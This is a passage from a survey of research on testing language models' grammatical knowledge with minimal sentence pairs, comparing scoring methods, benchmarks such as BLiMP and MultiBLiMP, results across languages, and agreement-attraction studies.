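The model answers A both times, so it is inconsistent, but it passes the pair. A constant preference for one letter cancels out in the average and would by itself give an accuracy of about 50%. The base model Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% with an order consistency of only 0.19, so its answers must have contained some information about the sentences. But a user who asked it once would usually get an answer that depended on the order.

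Hu and Frank scored each order separately and averaged the successes, which would give the invented model 50%. Pythia and OLMo might therefore have scored at chance partly because a preference for one answer hid a weak sensitivity to grammar.

The Ukrainian study compared asking with probability only for the four models with an order consistency above 0.6. Three showed no significant difference in accuracy. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did better by probability, scoring 76.6% compared with 73.1% when asked. It passed 10.4% of pairs only by probability and 6.9% only when asked. Lapa, another instruction-tuned model, narrowly missed the cut-off with a consistency of 0.57. It did better when asked, scoring 98.6% compared with 88.6% by probability.

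### The Ukrainian vocative

The pairs cover five points of standard usage, with subject-verb agreement as a control. These points include calques, which are expressions modelled on Russian, and the vocative, the form a name takes when you address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative of "Oleh" in "Olezhe, zaidy" ("Oleh, come in"). The incorrect version uses the ordinary form, "Oleh, zaidy". The table gives the average accuracy of all 19 models in per cent.

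| Phenomenon | Pairs | Probability | Probability per token | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 300 | 95.1 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 |
| Noun form after a numeral | 300 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.6 |
| Case after particular verbs | 60 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Calques | 184 | 77.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

The models assigned a higher probability to the wrong form of address in about six cases out of seven, partly because vocative forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer. Dividing by the number of tokens roughly doubles the accuracy, but it remains well below chance, and the scores for everything else fall.

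Three of the models had further training for Ukrainian. Without them, accuracy on the vocative was only 7.9% by total probability and 22.7% per token. The researchers compared two of the adapted models with the models they were built from. The base version of Lapa scored 88.9% overall, up from 80.1% for Gemma 3 12B. It passed 164 pairs that Gemma failed and failed 37 that Gemma passed. On the vocative it scored 56.0%, up from 26.7%, and both models scored 100% on agreement. MamayLM scored 51.0% on the vocative, up from 24.7% for Gemma 3 4B, but its developers also merged several models, so Ukrainian text may not account for all of the gain.

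When scored per token, the base version of Lapa reached 95.0% on the vocative. The researchers take this as proof that the other models' low scores are not an artefact of measurement. It does show that a model can learn the form, but the same model's rise from 56% to 95% also shows how much the result depends on the scoring method.

Whether these errors are failures of grammar depends on the standard. The researchers took the correct forms from an official orthography and usage handbooks, not from what speakers accept. The calques that models found hardest were those that Ukrainians use all the time. The standard phrase for raising a question is "porushyty pytannia", but journalists commonly write "pidniaty pytannia". Even the adapted models preferred the standard phrase in only 25% of pairs. Training on more Ukrainian text is unlikely to stop models from preferring a form that is common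 in that text.

### Larger and newer models

Recent large models often do better when asked than when scored by sentence probability. White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP's 67 paradigms with common, rare and very rare words, and scored several models both by the probability they gave each sentence and by the probability they gave the answer "yes". The table shows average accuracy in per cent for three models before and after instruction tuning.

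| Model | Base, probability | Base, asked | Tuned, probability | Tuned, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 81.1 | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 87.2 |

A smaller base model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored 77.3% by probability but only 52.9% when asked which sentence was correct, in line with Hu and Frank's results. Instruction tuning raised prompted accuracy in all three large models, but in Gemma it also lowered accuracy measured by probability by 18.5 points. White and Arase suggest that a tuned model's probabilities partly reflect the format of a conversation, in which a bare sentence is unusual. The drop is therefore poor evidence that tuning removed grammatical knowledge. The Ukrainian study also found lower accuracy by probability after tuning in five of six models, but the drops were much smaller.

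Asking can also work better for sentences that a model would rarely write. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters on which word in a sentence should be emphasized. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both are grammatical, so only the context makes one better. The test has 282 such pairs, with the emphasis marked in eight ways, such as capitals or bold type.

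All 17 models scored above chance when judged by which sentence they gave the higher probability, and the smaller ones did worse when asked which sentence was correct. But Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence in 95.3% of cases with one prompt and 91.7% with another, well above its score by probability. Pasternak proposes that models seldom add emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison between them is noisy. When the prompt contains both sentences, the model doesn't have to predict them.

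To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell less when models were asked to choose between two sentences than when their probabilities were compared. The number of cases in which asking was significantly better rose from five to twelve. Accuracy on yes/no questions about single sentences stayed close to chance, although better wording might have helped.

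Tang and Qu's experiment with validators showed that the leading companies' closed models are also good at choosing between sentences, though the models did worse when they rated each sentence separately.

Ratings can also depend on things other than grammar. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate the acceptability of general statements such as "Lions have manes". The ratings depended most on whether the model treated the statement as true. Truth is a reasonable basis for judging acceptability, but a prompt meant to test grammar has to exclude it.

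A correct answer also doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Large models are trained on text that includes grammar books, and a model might apply a rule from one when asked but not follow it when writing. Pasternak discusses a 2025 study by Song, Hu and Mahowald that found no sign that models consult their own probabilities when they judge sentences. If they don't, their judgements could reflect factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe. Pasternak offers another reading, in which asking tests how a model interprets text and probabilities test how it produces text, so neither would be the one true measure of its grammar. The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, partly because Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect.

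### When a provider hides the probabilities

Researchers can choose between the two methods only if they can get the model's probabilities. OpenAI stopped giving users the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Without them, researchers can't calculate the probability of a given sentence and have to ask the model instead. A wrong answer could then mean either that the model lacks the rule or that it handled the question badly.

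Repeated questions recover only part of the missing information. If a model says "yes" with probability p, the share of "yes" in n independent answers has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.8, the standard error is about 0.13 with ten answers and 0.013 with a thousand, so one can estimate how strongly a model leans towards an answer by sampling enough answers. Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of a whole sentence. GPT-2 gives "\*Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, so one would have to sample about 560 trillion texts to expect to see it once.

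Researchers can ask a closed model about each pair in both orders and report how often the answers agree. But they can't directly check whether it shares the preference for the wrong form of address that the Ukrainian study found in open models. It might choose the vocative when asked which form is correct and still tend to write the incorrect "Oleh, zaidy". Researchers could find such a habit in samples of its writing if the form is common enough, but samples don't directly compare two chosen sentences.

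## Which parts of grammar do models get right, and in which languages?

Language models get nearly all English pairs that test simple agreement right. They do less well on pairs that depend on the meaning of words such as "ever" and "each", or on which verbs can take an object. In other languages, accuracy depends heavily on how much text in that language the model was trained on.

### English grammar in 2020

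Warstadt and colleagues divided BLiMP's 67 paradigms into 12 groups and tested four models on them. The 5-gram model used counts from 3.1 billion tokens of newspaper text. The LSTM and the transformer Transformer-XL each learned from roughly 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and GPT-2 learned from an estimated 8 billion tokens of web pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Human accuracy is the share of individual judgements that matched the label.

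| Group | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / \*herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / \*chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / \*disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
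| Ellipsis | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several / \*one museum and Eva passed several big | 36.9 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / \*broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what / \*that many waiters find | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / \*unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
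| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / \*himself | 64.4 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / \*ever tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / \*boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / \*at most six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
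| Islands | Whose hat should Tonya wear? / \*Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All pairs | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was within about two points of people on all three kinds of agreement. It was 14 to 15 points behind on quantifiers and islands, and 12 behind on argument structure, which concerns the objects and other phrases a verb can take. This last gap is surprising because a verb and its object are usually next to each other. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty learning what kind of event a verb describes. Many verbs also have a second use. For example, "boast" usually takes no object, but it has one in "The spa boasts 10 pools".

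Binding rules determine which noun a pronoun can refer to. "Himself" must refer to a noun in its own clause, so in "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" it can't refer to Carlos. By contrast, semantic theories often explain errors with polarity items and quantifiers as contradictions or failed presuppositions, which may be harder to learn from text than a pattern of word endings.

Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the two smaller neural models on different amounts of text. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that these models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on polarity items and islands. GPT-2's scores suggest that this estimate was too pessimistic. GPT-2 was trained on about 80 times as much text as Transformer-XL. Based on the trend, that much more text should add three or four points on polarity items, but GPT-2 scored 24 points higher. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL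 also differ in other ways, so the extra text may not account for the whole difference.

### The same rule can give very different scores

In English, "there is" can't normally introduce a phrase with "all" or "each". BLiMP tests this restriction with two paradigms:

- There aren't many lights darkening. / \*There aren't all lights darkening.
- Each book is there disturbing Margaret. / \*There is each book disturbing Margaret.

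GPT-2 scored 99% on pairs with "many" and "all" but only 24% on pairs with "each". People scored 94% and 76%. "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" is grammatical but strange, and "There is" is a much more common way to begin a sentence. A model could therefore have learned that "each" can't follow "there is" and still give the wrong sentence, "There is each book disturbing Margaret", the higher probability.

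The kind of training text can have a similar effect. The 5-gram model, the LSTM and Transformer-XL passed only 1% to 2% of pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "\*Monica should ever grin." They learned from newspapers and encyclopaedias, which contain few questions, and this probably explains much of their low scores. GPT-2, which learned from web pages, scored 67%, and people scored 98%.

Other paradigms are too easy. The 5-gram model scored 100% on pairs like "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and "\*Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne", probably because "that herself" is rare. A group's average therefore depends on which paradigms it includes, and Warstadt and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about a rule from a single paradigm.

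### Larger models have made little progress on BLiMP

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, report 83.4% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 84.2% for the version with 70 billion. The larger version scores less than three points higher than the GPT-2 in the table, although it has about 90 times as many parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Even this gain is uncertain, since Warstadt and colleagues report about 84% for four sizes of GPT-2 in another part of their study. White and Arase found an average of 79.7% for seven base models, including two from the Gemma 4 series of 2026.

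Size also makes little difference within a family of models. On the pairs that White and Arase rebuilt with common and rare words, the larger model scored 0.1 points higher than the smaller one for Gemma 4 and 0.4 points higher for Llama 3.1, but 1.3 points lower for Qwen2.5.

Renduchintala and Bhatia list four paradigms that remain hard. The table compares their Llama 3 results with the 2020 results for GPT-2 and people, in per cent.

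| Pair | People | GPT-2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal … / \*Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal … | 72 | 85 | 61 | 64 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / \*It's herself who criticized Karen | 78 | 37 | 55 | 50 |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret / \*There is each book disturbing Margaret | 76 | 24 | 62 | 58 |
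| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed / \*Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain | 61 | 35 | 56 | 50 |

The 70-billion-parameter model does worse than the smaller one on three of the four. More training doesn't always help either. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a small GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens, its accuracy on pairs like the one with "herself" rose and then fell.

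### Do bad pairs explain the gap?

Bad pairs explain part of the low scores on these four paradigms, which are all among the ten where people agreed least with BLiMP's labels. But the larger Llama 3 still scores 8 to 28 points below people on them.

Clearly defective pairs are rare. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) covers fifteen phenomena from BLiMP and excludes six pairs because their two sentences are identical. Disputed labels are more common, at about 5.5% of the English pairs that Tang and Qu examined. But Llama 3 70B fails about 16% of BLiMP, so even if it failed every disputed pair, its failures on undisputed pairs would still make up about 10% of the benchmark.

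How far Llama 3 70B falls below human accuracy depends on whether people are scored individually or by majority vote. Individual crowd workers matched the label 88.6% of the time, about four percentage points more than the model, while their majority vote matched it on 96.4% of pairs. The majority vote is a better guide to what speakers accept because it cancels out careless answers.

Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. One paradigm contrasts "Aaron breaks the glass" with "\*Aaron appeared the glass". On White and Arase's common-word version, six base models averaged 73.3% by sentence probability but 93.1% by their answers to a yes/no question. For the binding paradigm that contrasts "Nancy could say every guy hides himself" with "\*Every guy could say Nancy hides himself", the figures were 65.3% and 90.5%. The models evidently have information about these contrasts that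 comparing sentence probabilities doesn't reveal. But on one paradigm with long-distance questions, the yes/no method lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 75.5%.

### Rare words

A model might pass a pair because it has often seen the words together. White and Arase tested this by replacing common nouns, verbs and adjectives with words that occur at most about once in six million words. In the pairs with these rare words, 86% of the word combinations they checked, such as a verb with its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP. Yet the average accuracy of the seven base models fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%, so familiar combinations can't explain most of their success.

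The losses were mostly in rules that require information about the individual word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "\*Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but not flounce it. Accuracy on this kind of passive was 14 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy on agreement pairs was mostly stable, and some pairs became easier, because the ending of a rare noun still shows whether it is plural.

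Three native speakers judged some of the pairs, and they also had trouble with rare words. In the paradigms that White and Arase had chosen because models got worse, the share of pairs on which the speakers couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on the rest fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. When White and Arase kept only pairs whose label at least two of the three speakers supported, the models' decline on yes/no questions shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear pairs account for perhaps a third of that decline.

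### SyntaxGym and perplexity

Hu and colleagues designed their 34 test suites, which became SyntaxGym, to rule out more of the ways a model can pass by accident. The suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard syntax textbook and fall into six groups: agreement, polarity items and reflexives, sentences that mislead the reader, expectations for large parts of a sentence, clauses nested within clauses, and long-distance dependencies.

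The researchers fixed in advance which comparisons a model must get right to pass an item. One suite measures the surprisal of "found" in four versions of the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". They differ in what follows "The child":

- A: kicked
- B: forgotten
- C: who was kicked
- D: who was forgotten

All four are grammatical, but A misleads readers into taking "kicked" for the main verb. "Forgotten" can't be a main verb here, and "who was" also removes the ambiguity. If S is the surprisal of "found", a model passes the item only if

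S(B) < S(A), S(C) < S(A), and S(C) − S(D) < S(A) − S(B)

The last condition requires the choice of verb to matter less once "who was" has made the structure clear. Suppose the surprisals from A to D are 14, 9, 8 and 7 bits. The verb makes a difference of 5 bits without "who was" and 1 bit with it, so the model passes. If the surprisals are 14, 9, 10 and 5 bits, the difference is 5 bits both times, so the model fails. It gives "found" a higher probability after "forgotten" than after "kicked", whether or not the structure is clear.

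Hu and colleagues compared 20 combinations of model type and amount of training text. The type of model affected the grammatical scores more than the amount of text did. GPT-2 models trained on 14 or 42 million tokens scored about as well as the published GPT-2, which was trained on more than 100 times as much text, although the smaller models' vocabulary of word pieces came from the published model. Perplexity was a poor guide to the scores, as the recurrent network trained on parse trees showed. Similarly, when GPT-2 used whole words instead of word pieces in preliminary tests, its perplexity remained good but its grammatical scores fell sharply.

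*Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) reports a similar mismatch among models that predict a sentence's structure along with its words. Some had better perplexity than others but lower SyntaxGym accuracy.

All these models are small by current standards, but the BLiMP results give indirect evidence about larger ones. More parameters and more training text normally improve perplexity, but they have hardly raised BLiMP scores. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's comparison, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens scored 80.1%, and SmolLM2, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 80%. However, Jumelet and colleagues found that the higher a model's perplexity on an individual sentence, the smaller its margin in favour of the correct version.

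### Agreement in 101 languages

For MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models on agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. They used a large collection of web text to estimate how common each language is. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Rare" languages are the least frequent 60%, "common" ones are the most frequent 10%, and the rest are in the middle.

| Model | Rare | Middle | Common | All languages |
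|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 80.3 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 85.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B, base | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 82.7 |

Every model does better on languages with more text. Larger models also do better here, unlike on BLiMP. Llama 3 scores 86.9% with 8 billion parameters and 90.2% with 70 billion, and the larger version is significantly better in 48 languages and worse in none. Most of the models score 98% or more on the English pairs, which leaves little room for improvement.

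Further training for conversation lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on average, after accounting for model family and size. As with the tuned Gemma 4 model on English pairs, part of this drop may arise because the models were tuned on conversations but tested on bare sentences.

Small models trained on a single language can do better than much larger multilingual ones. The Goldfish models have about 125 million parameters each and were trained on at most one gigabyte of text per language. In the 70 of the 101 languages that have a Goldfish model, they averaged 93.8%, against 92.6% for Llama 3 70B and 93.2% for Gemma 3 27B. They were significantly better than Llama 3 8B in 39 languages and worse in seven. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the quantity and quality of the training text or from the difficulty of fitting so many languages into one model.

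### Romanian, Tatar and other broader sets

Agreement is only one part of grammar, so several teams have built broader test sets for single languages. BLiMP-RO covers 50 Romanian phenomena in ten domains. The table shows percentage accuracy in seven of these domains for people, two models pretrained on Romanian, and a GPT-2 that Popa and colleagues trained on about 10 million words of captions from children's videos. People judged only the hand-written pairs, while the models' figures also include the generated ones.

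| Domain | People | RoGPT2 | RoBERT | GPT-2, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.4 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 65.2 |
| Object marking | 90.1 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 67.1 |
| Clitic pronouns | 96.5 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| Binding | 91.5 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Word order and movement | 97.9 | 91.9 | 95.4 | 76.2 |
| Negation | 94.9 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 71.7 |
| Omitted subjects | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 74.4 |

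Romanian puts "pe" before some direct objects, depending partly on whether they refer to a person or a thing. People find this domain the hardest, and both pretrained models match the labels there more often than people do. All three models are weak on binding. Agreement is one of the hardest domains for the GPT-2 trained on captions.

Popa and colleagues also trained models on 15 different amounts of caption text, from 0.1 to 8.2 million words. Each tenfold increase raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-2 and 9.1 for GPT-BERT. This rate can't continue for long, since a model at 72% would reach 100% after about three more tenfold increases. On English BLiMP, Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 gained only 5.4 points when its training data grew a hundredfold, from 100 million to 10 billion tokens.

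*TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) tests eight models on Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers, using 1,248 pairs that cover 16 phenomena. The table gives accuracy in per cent when sentences are compared by total probability and by probability per byte, which corrects for length.

| Model | Parameters | Total | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit, Tatar only | 478 million | 97.5 | 95.8 |
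| Goldfish, Tatar only | 125 million | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Tweety, adapted to Tatar | 7 billion | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 92.4 | 83.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 81.1 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 80.3 | 67.7 |
| mGPT, lightly tuned on Tatar | 1.3 billion | 73.6 | 63.9 |

The two models trained only on Tatar score highest, as the Goldfish results on MultiBLiMP would suggest. About a quarter of the grammatical sentences come from Tatar prose and poetry, so some of them may be in the literary text that TATlit was trained on. Goldfish scores just as well with a different training corpus, so this overlap probably isn't the main reason for the gap between these two models and the rest. A native speaker approved every pair, but Saetov and Gaynullin have not yet collected independent judgements to compare the models against.

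Chinese, Dutch and Turkish also have broad sets of minimal pairs. ZhoBLiMP adapts English paradigms to Chinese and adds others from Chinese syntax journals and textbooks. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B passes 84% of pairs in the Dutch set, BLiMP-NL. TurBLiMP has 1,000 Turkish pairs for each of 16 phenomena, and 15 of the Tatar phenomena come from it.

### What English-based designs miss

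English has fairly rigid word order and no case endings on nouns apart from the possessive. BLiMP therefore has many pairs in which a word is missing or out of place, but no paradigm that tests case on nouns. In Tatar, case endings show what role a noun plays, so Saetov and Gaynullin test argument structure by putting the object in the wrong case. Other languages have systems with no English counterpart. Jumelet and colleagues point to a 2025 set by Kryvosheieva and Levy that tests noun classes in Swahili, verb agreement in Basque, and Hindi's split ergativity, in which only some sentences mark the subject with a special case.

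Free word order makes it harder to write an ungrammatical sentence. Tatar speakers move phrases around for emphasis, so a reordered sentence is often just less common. In a pair based on word order, one sentence has to break a grammatical rule, or the pair tests only which order is more common. Word order can also change how verbs agree with their subjects. In Dutch, "you do" is "jij doet", but the verb loses its ending when it comes before "jij", as in "doe jij". Arabic verbs don't take a plural ending when they come before the subject.

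Pairs in different languages can share a category name but test different things. The "island" pairs in the Tatar set move a question word into or out of a participial clause, which differs from the English restriction on questions. Qwen3 scores 51% on these pairs, which is at chance, but that doesn't show that it has trouble with islands in the English sense.

The rules for building pairs can also exclude whole areas of grammar. Tatar suffixes change their vowels to match the word they attach to, which is called vowel harmony, so the plural of "kitap" ("book") is "kitaplar" and not "\*kitaplär". Saetov and Gaynullin call vowel harmony and similar sound changes in suffixes the part of the grammar that native speakers notice first. But their set can't test vowel harmony, because it allows only real words in the unacceptable sentence and a form that violates vowel harmony is not a word. BLiMP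 likewise leaves out forms such as "breaked", because some models have no token for them. Such rules are meant to stop a model from passing merely because a string is unfamiliar. Saetov and Gaynullin propose allowing non-words in tests of vowel harmony and comparing forms that differ by a single vowel.

### Why scores from different sets can't be compared

A higher score on one language's test set doesn't show that a model knows that language better, because the same models can score quite differently on two sets for a single language. In Romanian, the four pretrained models scored 82% to 92% on the hand-written pairs of BLiMP-RO and 94% to 98% on MultiBLiMP. In French, by contrast, the 77 models tested in *QFrBLiMP* (2025) scored consistently higher on its Quebec French pairs than on MultiBLiMP.

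The sets differ in which phenomena they cover, where their sentences come from and how strictly people checked them. The scoring methods also differ. Popa and colleagues use SLOR, Saetov and Gaynullin prefer probability per byte, and Jumelet and colleagues use total probability. Switching between the last two changes Qwen3's result on Tatar by ten points. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* uses a different task, in which both English sentences are grammatical and the model has to prefer the one that correctly translates a signed video.

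Comparisons within a set are safer than comparisons across sets, whether they are between two models or between a model and people who judged the same pairs. Some trends also agree across sets. With each tenfold increase in training text, Popa and colleagues' GPT-2 gained 8.6 points on BLiMP-RO and 8.3 on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP, although the two sets have different sentences and MultiBLiMP tests only agreement.

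## Do models follow sentence structure or surface cues?

A model can choose the right verb form without identifying the subject. In most English sentences, the subject is the noun nearest the verb or the first noun, and many subjects and verbs often occur together. A model relying on any of these cues would usually be right. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of early work on this question, treats agreement as a standard example of a rule that depends on how words group together rather than their order. To test whether a model follows this rule, researchers need sentences in which the cues favour the wrong verb form.

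Marvin and Linzen's templates include "The farmer that the parents love swims". "Parents" is the subject of "love", and "farmer" is the subject of "swims".

| Strategy | First verb | Second verb |
|---|---|---|
| Find the subject | love | swims |
| Match the nearest noun | love | \*swim |
| Match the first noun | \*loves | swims |

A model that matches each verb to the nearest noun gets "swims" wrong, because the nearest noun is the attractor "parents". A model that matches each verb to the first noun gets "swims" right but "love" wrong. A model that has only memorised word pairs may get "love" right from the pair "parents love", but this doesn't help it with "swims".

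BLiMP's subject-verb agreement pairs do not distinguish a model that follows sentence structure from one that matches every verb to the first noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that in four of the six paradigms, the verb directly follows the subject. The other two have an attractor, but the subject is always the first noun, so both models would pass all six.

### LSTMs with and without direct training

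For their 2016 study, Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They used 9% of these to train a small LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on 90%. The network made errors in fewer than 1% of cases.

To test how much of this success required more than the nouns, they trained two more LSTMs on the nouns alone, in their original order. These made errors in only 4% to 5% of all cases. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, they were wrong 40% and 46% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the network trained on every word. That network evidently used words such as "of" and "that" to identify the subject. Its error rate rose from 9.9% on relative clauses that began with a word like "that" to 25% on those that didn't, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

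LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did much worse. Linzen and colleagues tested a small one of their own and one from Google with about a billion parameters, then among the best language models. On sentences with one attractor, Google's model was wrong 28.5% of the time, not much better than the small model's 32.6%. With four attractors, Google's model did worse than a rule that always chose the singular. The researchers concluded that LSTMs needed more direct training to learn agreement.

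*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned this conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word in a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia and tested it on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. The LSTM made far fewer errors than Google's model and almost as few as the network with direct training. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning of the training settings but did not establish which differences from Google's model mattered.

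### Grammatical nonsense

Meaning can also reveal the right verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove this clue, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences with at least three words between the two that agree, and replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model still has to prefer "finds" to "find".

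They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence and tested three kinds of model, including an LSTM limited to five words at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
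| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The 5-gram model did about as well on nonsense sentences as a rule that always picks the more frequent form. The full LSTM scored 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on meaningful ones but still did much better than the 5-gram model, so familiar word combinations can't explain most of its success.

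Nonsense sentences can still contain other shortcuts, because replacing words with random ones leaves their grammatical endings in place. In Hebrew and Russian, the five-word LSTM was only about three points behind the full one, which suggests that many sentences have evidence near the tested word. In the Italian "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), the test treats "giovanile" as agreeing with "inutile", but "festivo" is closer and also singular.

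In English, which has fewer endings, the full LSTM led the five-word one by 16 points. But the English test has only 41 original sentences and two constructions. In the construction where a clause separates the subject from its verb, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% on real sentences to 68.7% on nonsense ones.

### Agreement across relative clauses

Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM on the same Wikipedia text with the same settings, but it did much worse on their templates. The table compares its accuracy with that of a 5-gram model, people recruited online, and GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 figures come from *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, which scored only the verb and left out some of the pairs.

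| Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 XL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs / \*laugh | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles / \*smile | 79 | 99 | 89 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles / \*smile | 50 | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| The officers that love the skater smile / \*smiles | 50 | 56 | 97 | 88 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims / \*swim | 50 | 50 | 99 | 85 |
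| The farmer that the parents love / \*loves swims | 50 | 84 | 98 | 78 |

The LSTM's 99% on sentences like the one about the bankers shows that it did not simply match the first noun. Its 50% on "swims" looks like guessing, but accuracy varied greatly with the number of the two nouns:

| Subject and intervening noun | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both singular | The author that the minister likes laughs | 83 | 96 |
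| Singular, then plural | The author that the ministers like laughs | 51 | 90 |
| Plural, then singular | The authors that the minister likes laugh | 18 | 77 |
| Both plural | The authors that the ministers like laugh | 50 | 80 |

A model that always matched the nearest noun would score 100, 0, 0 and 100. One that always chose the singular would score 100, 100, 0 and 0. The average of the two is 100, 50, 0 and 50, which is close to the LSTM's pattern. The LSTM's overall score of 50% may therefore come from a mix of these two shortcuts.

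Marvin and Linzen think their sentences are harder than the ones Gulordava and colleagues found in real text. Formatting may also have lowered accuracy, since another LSTM did better on most of Marvin and Linzen's templates with capitalisation.

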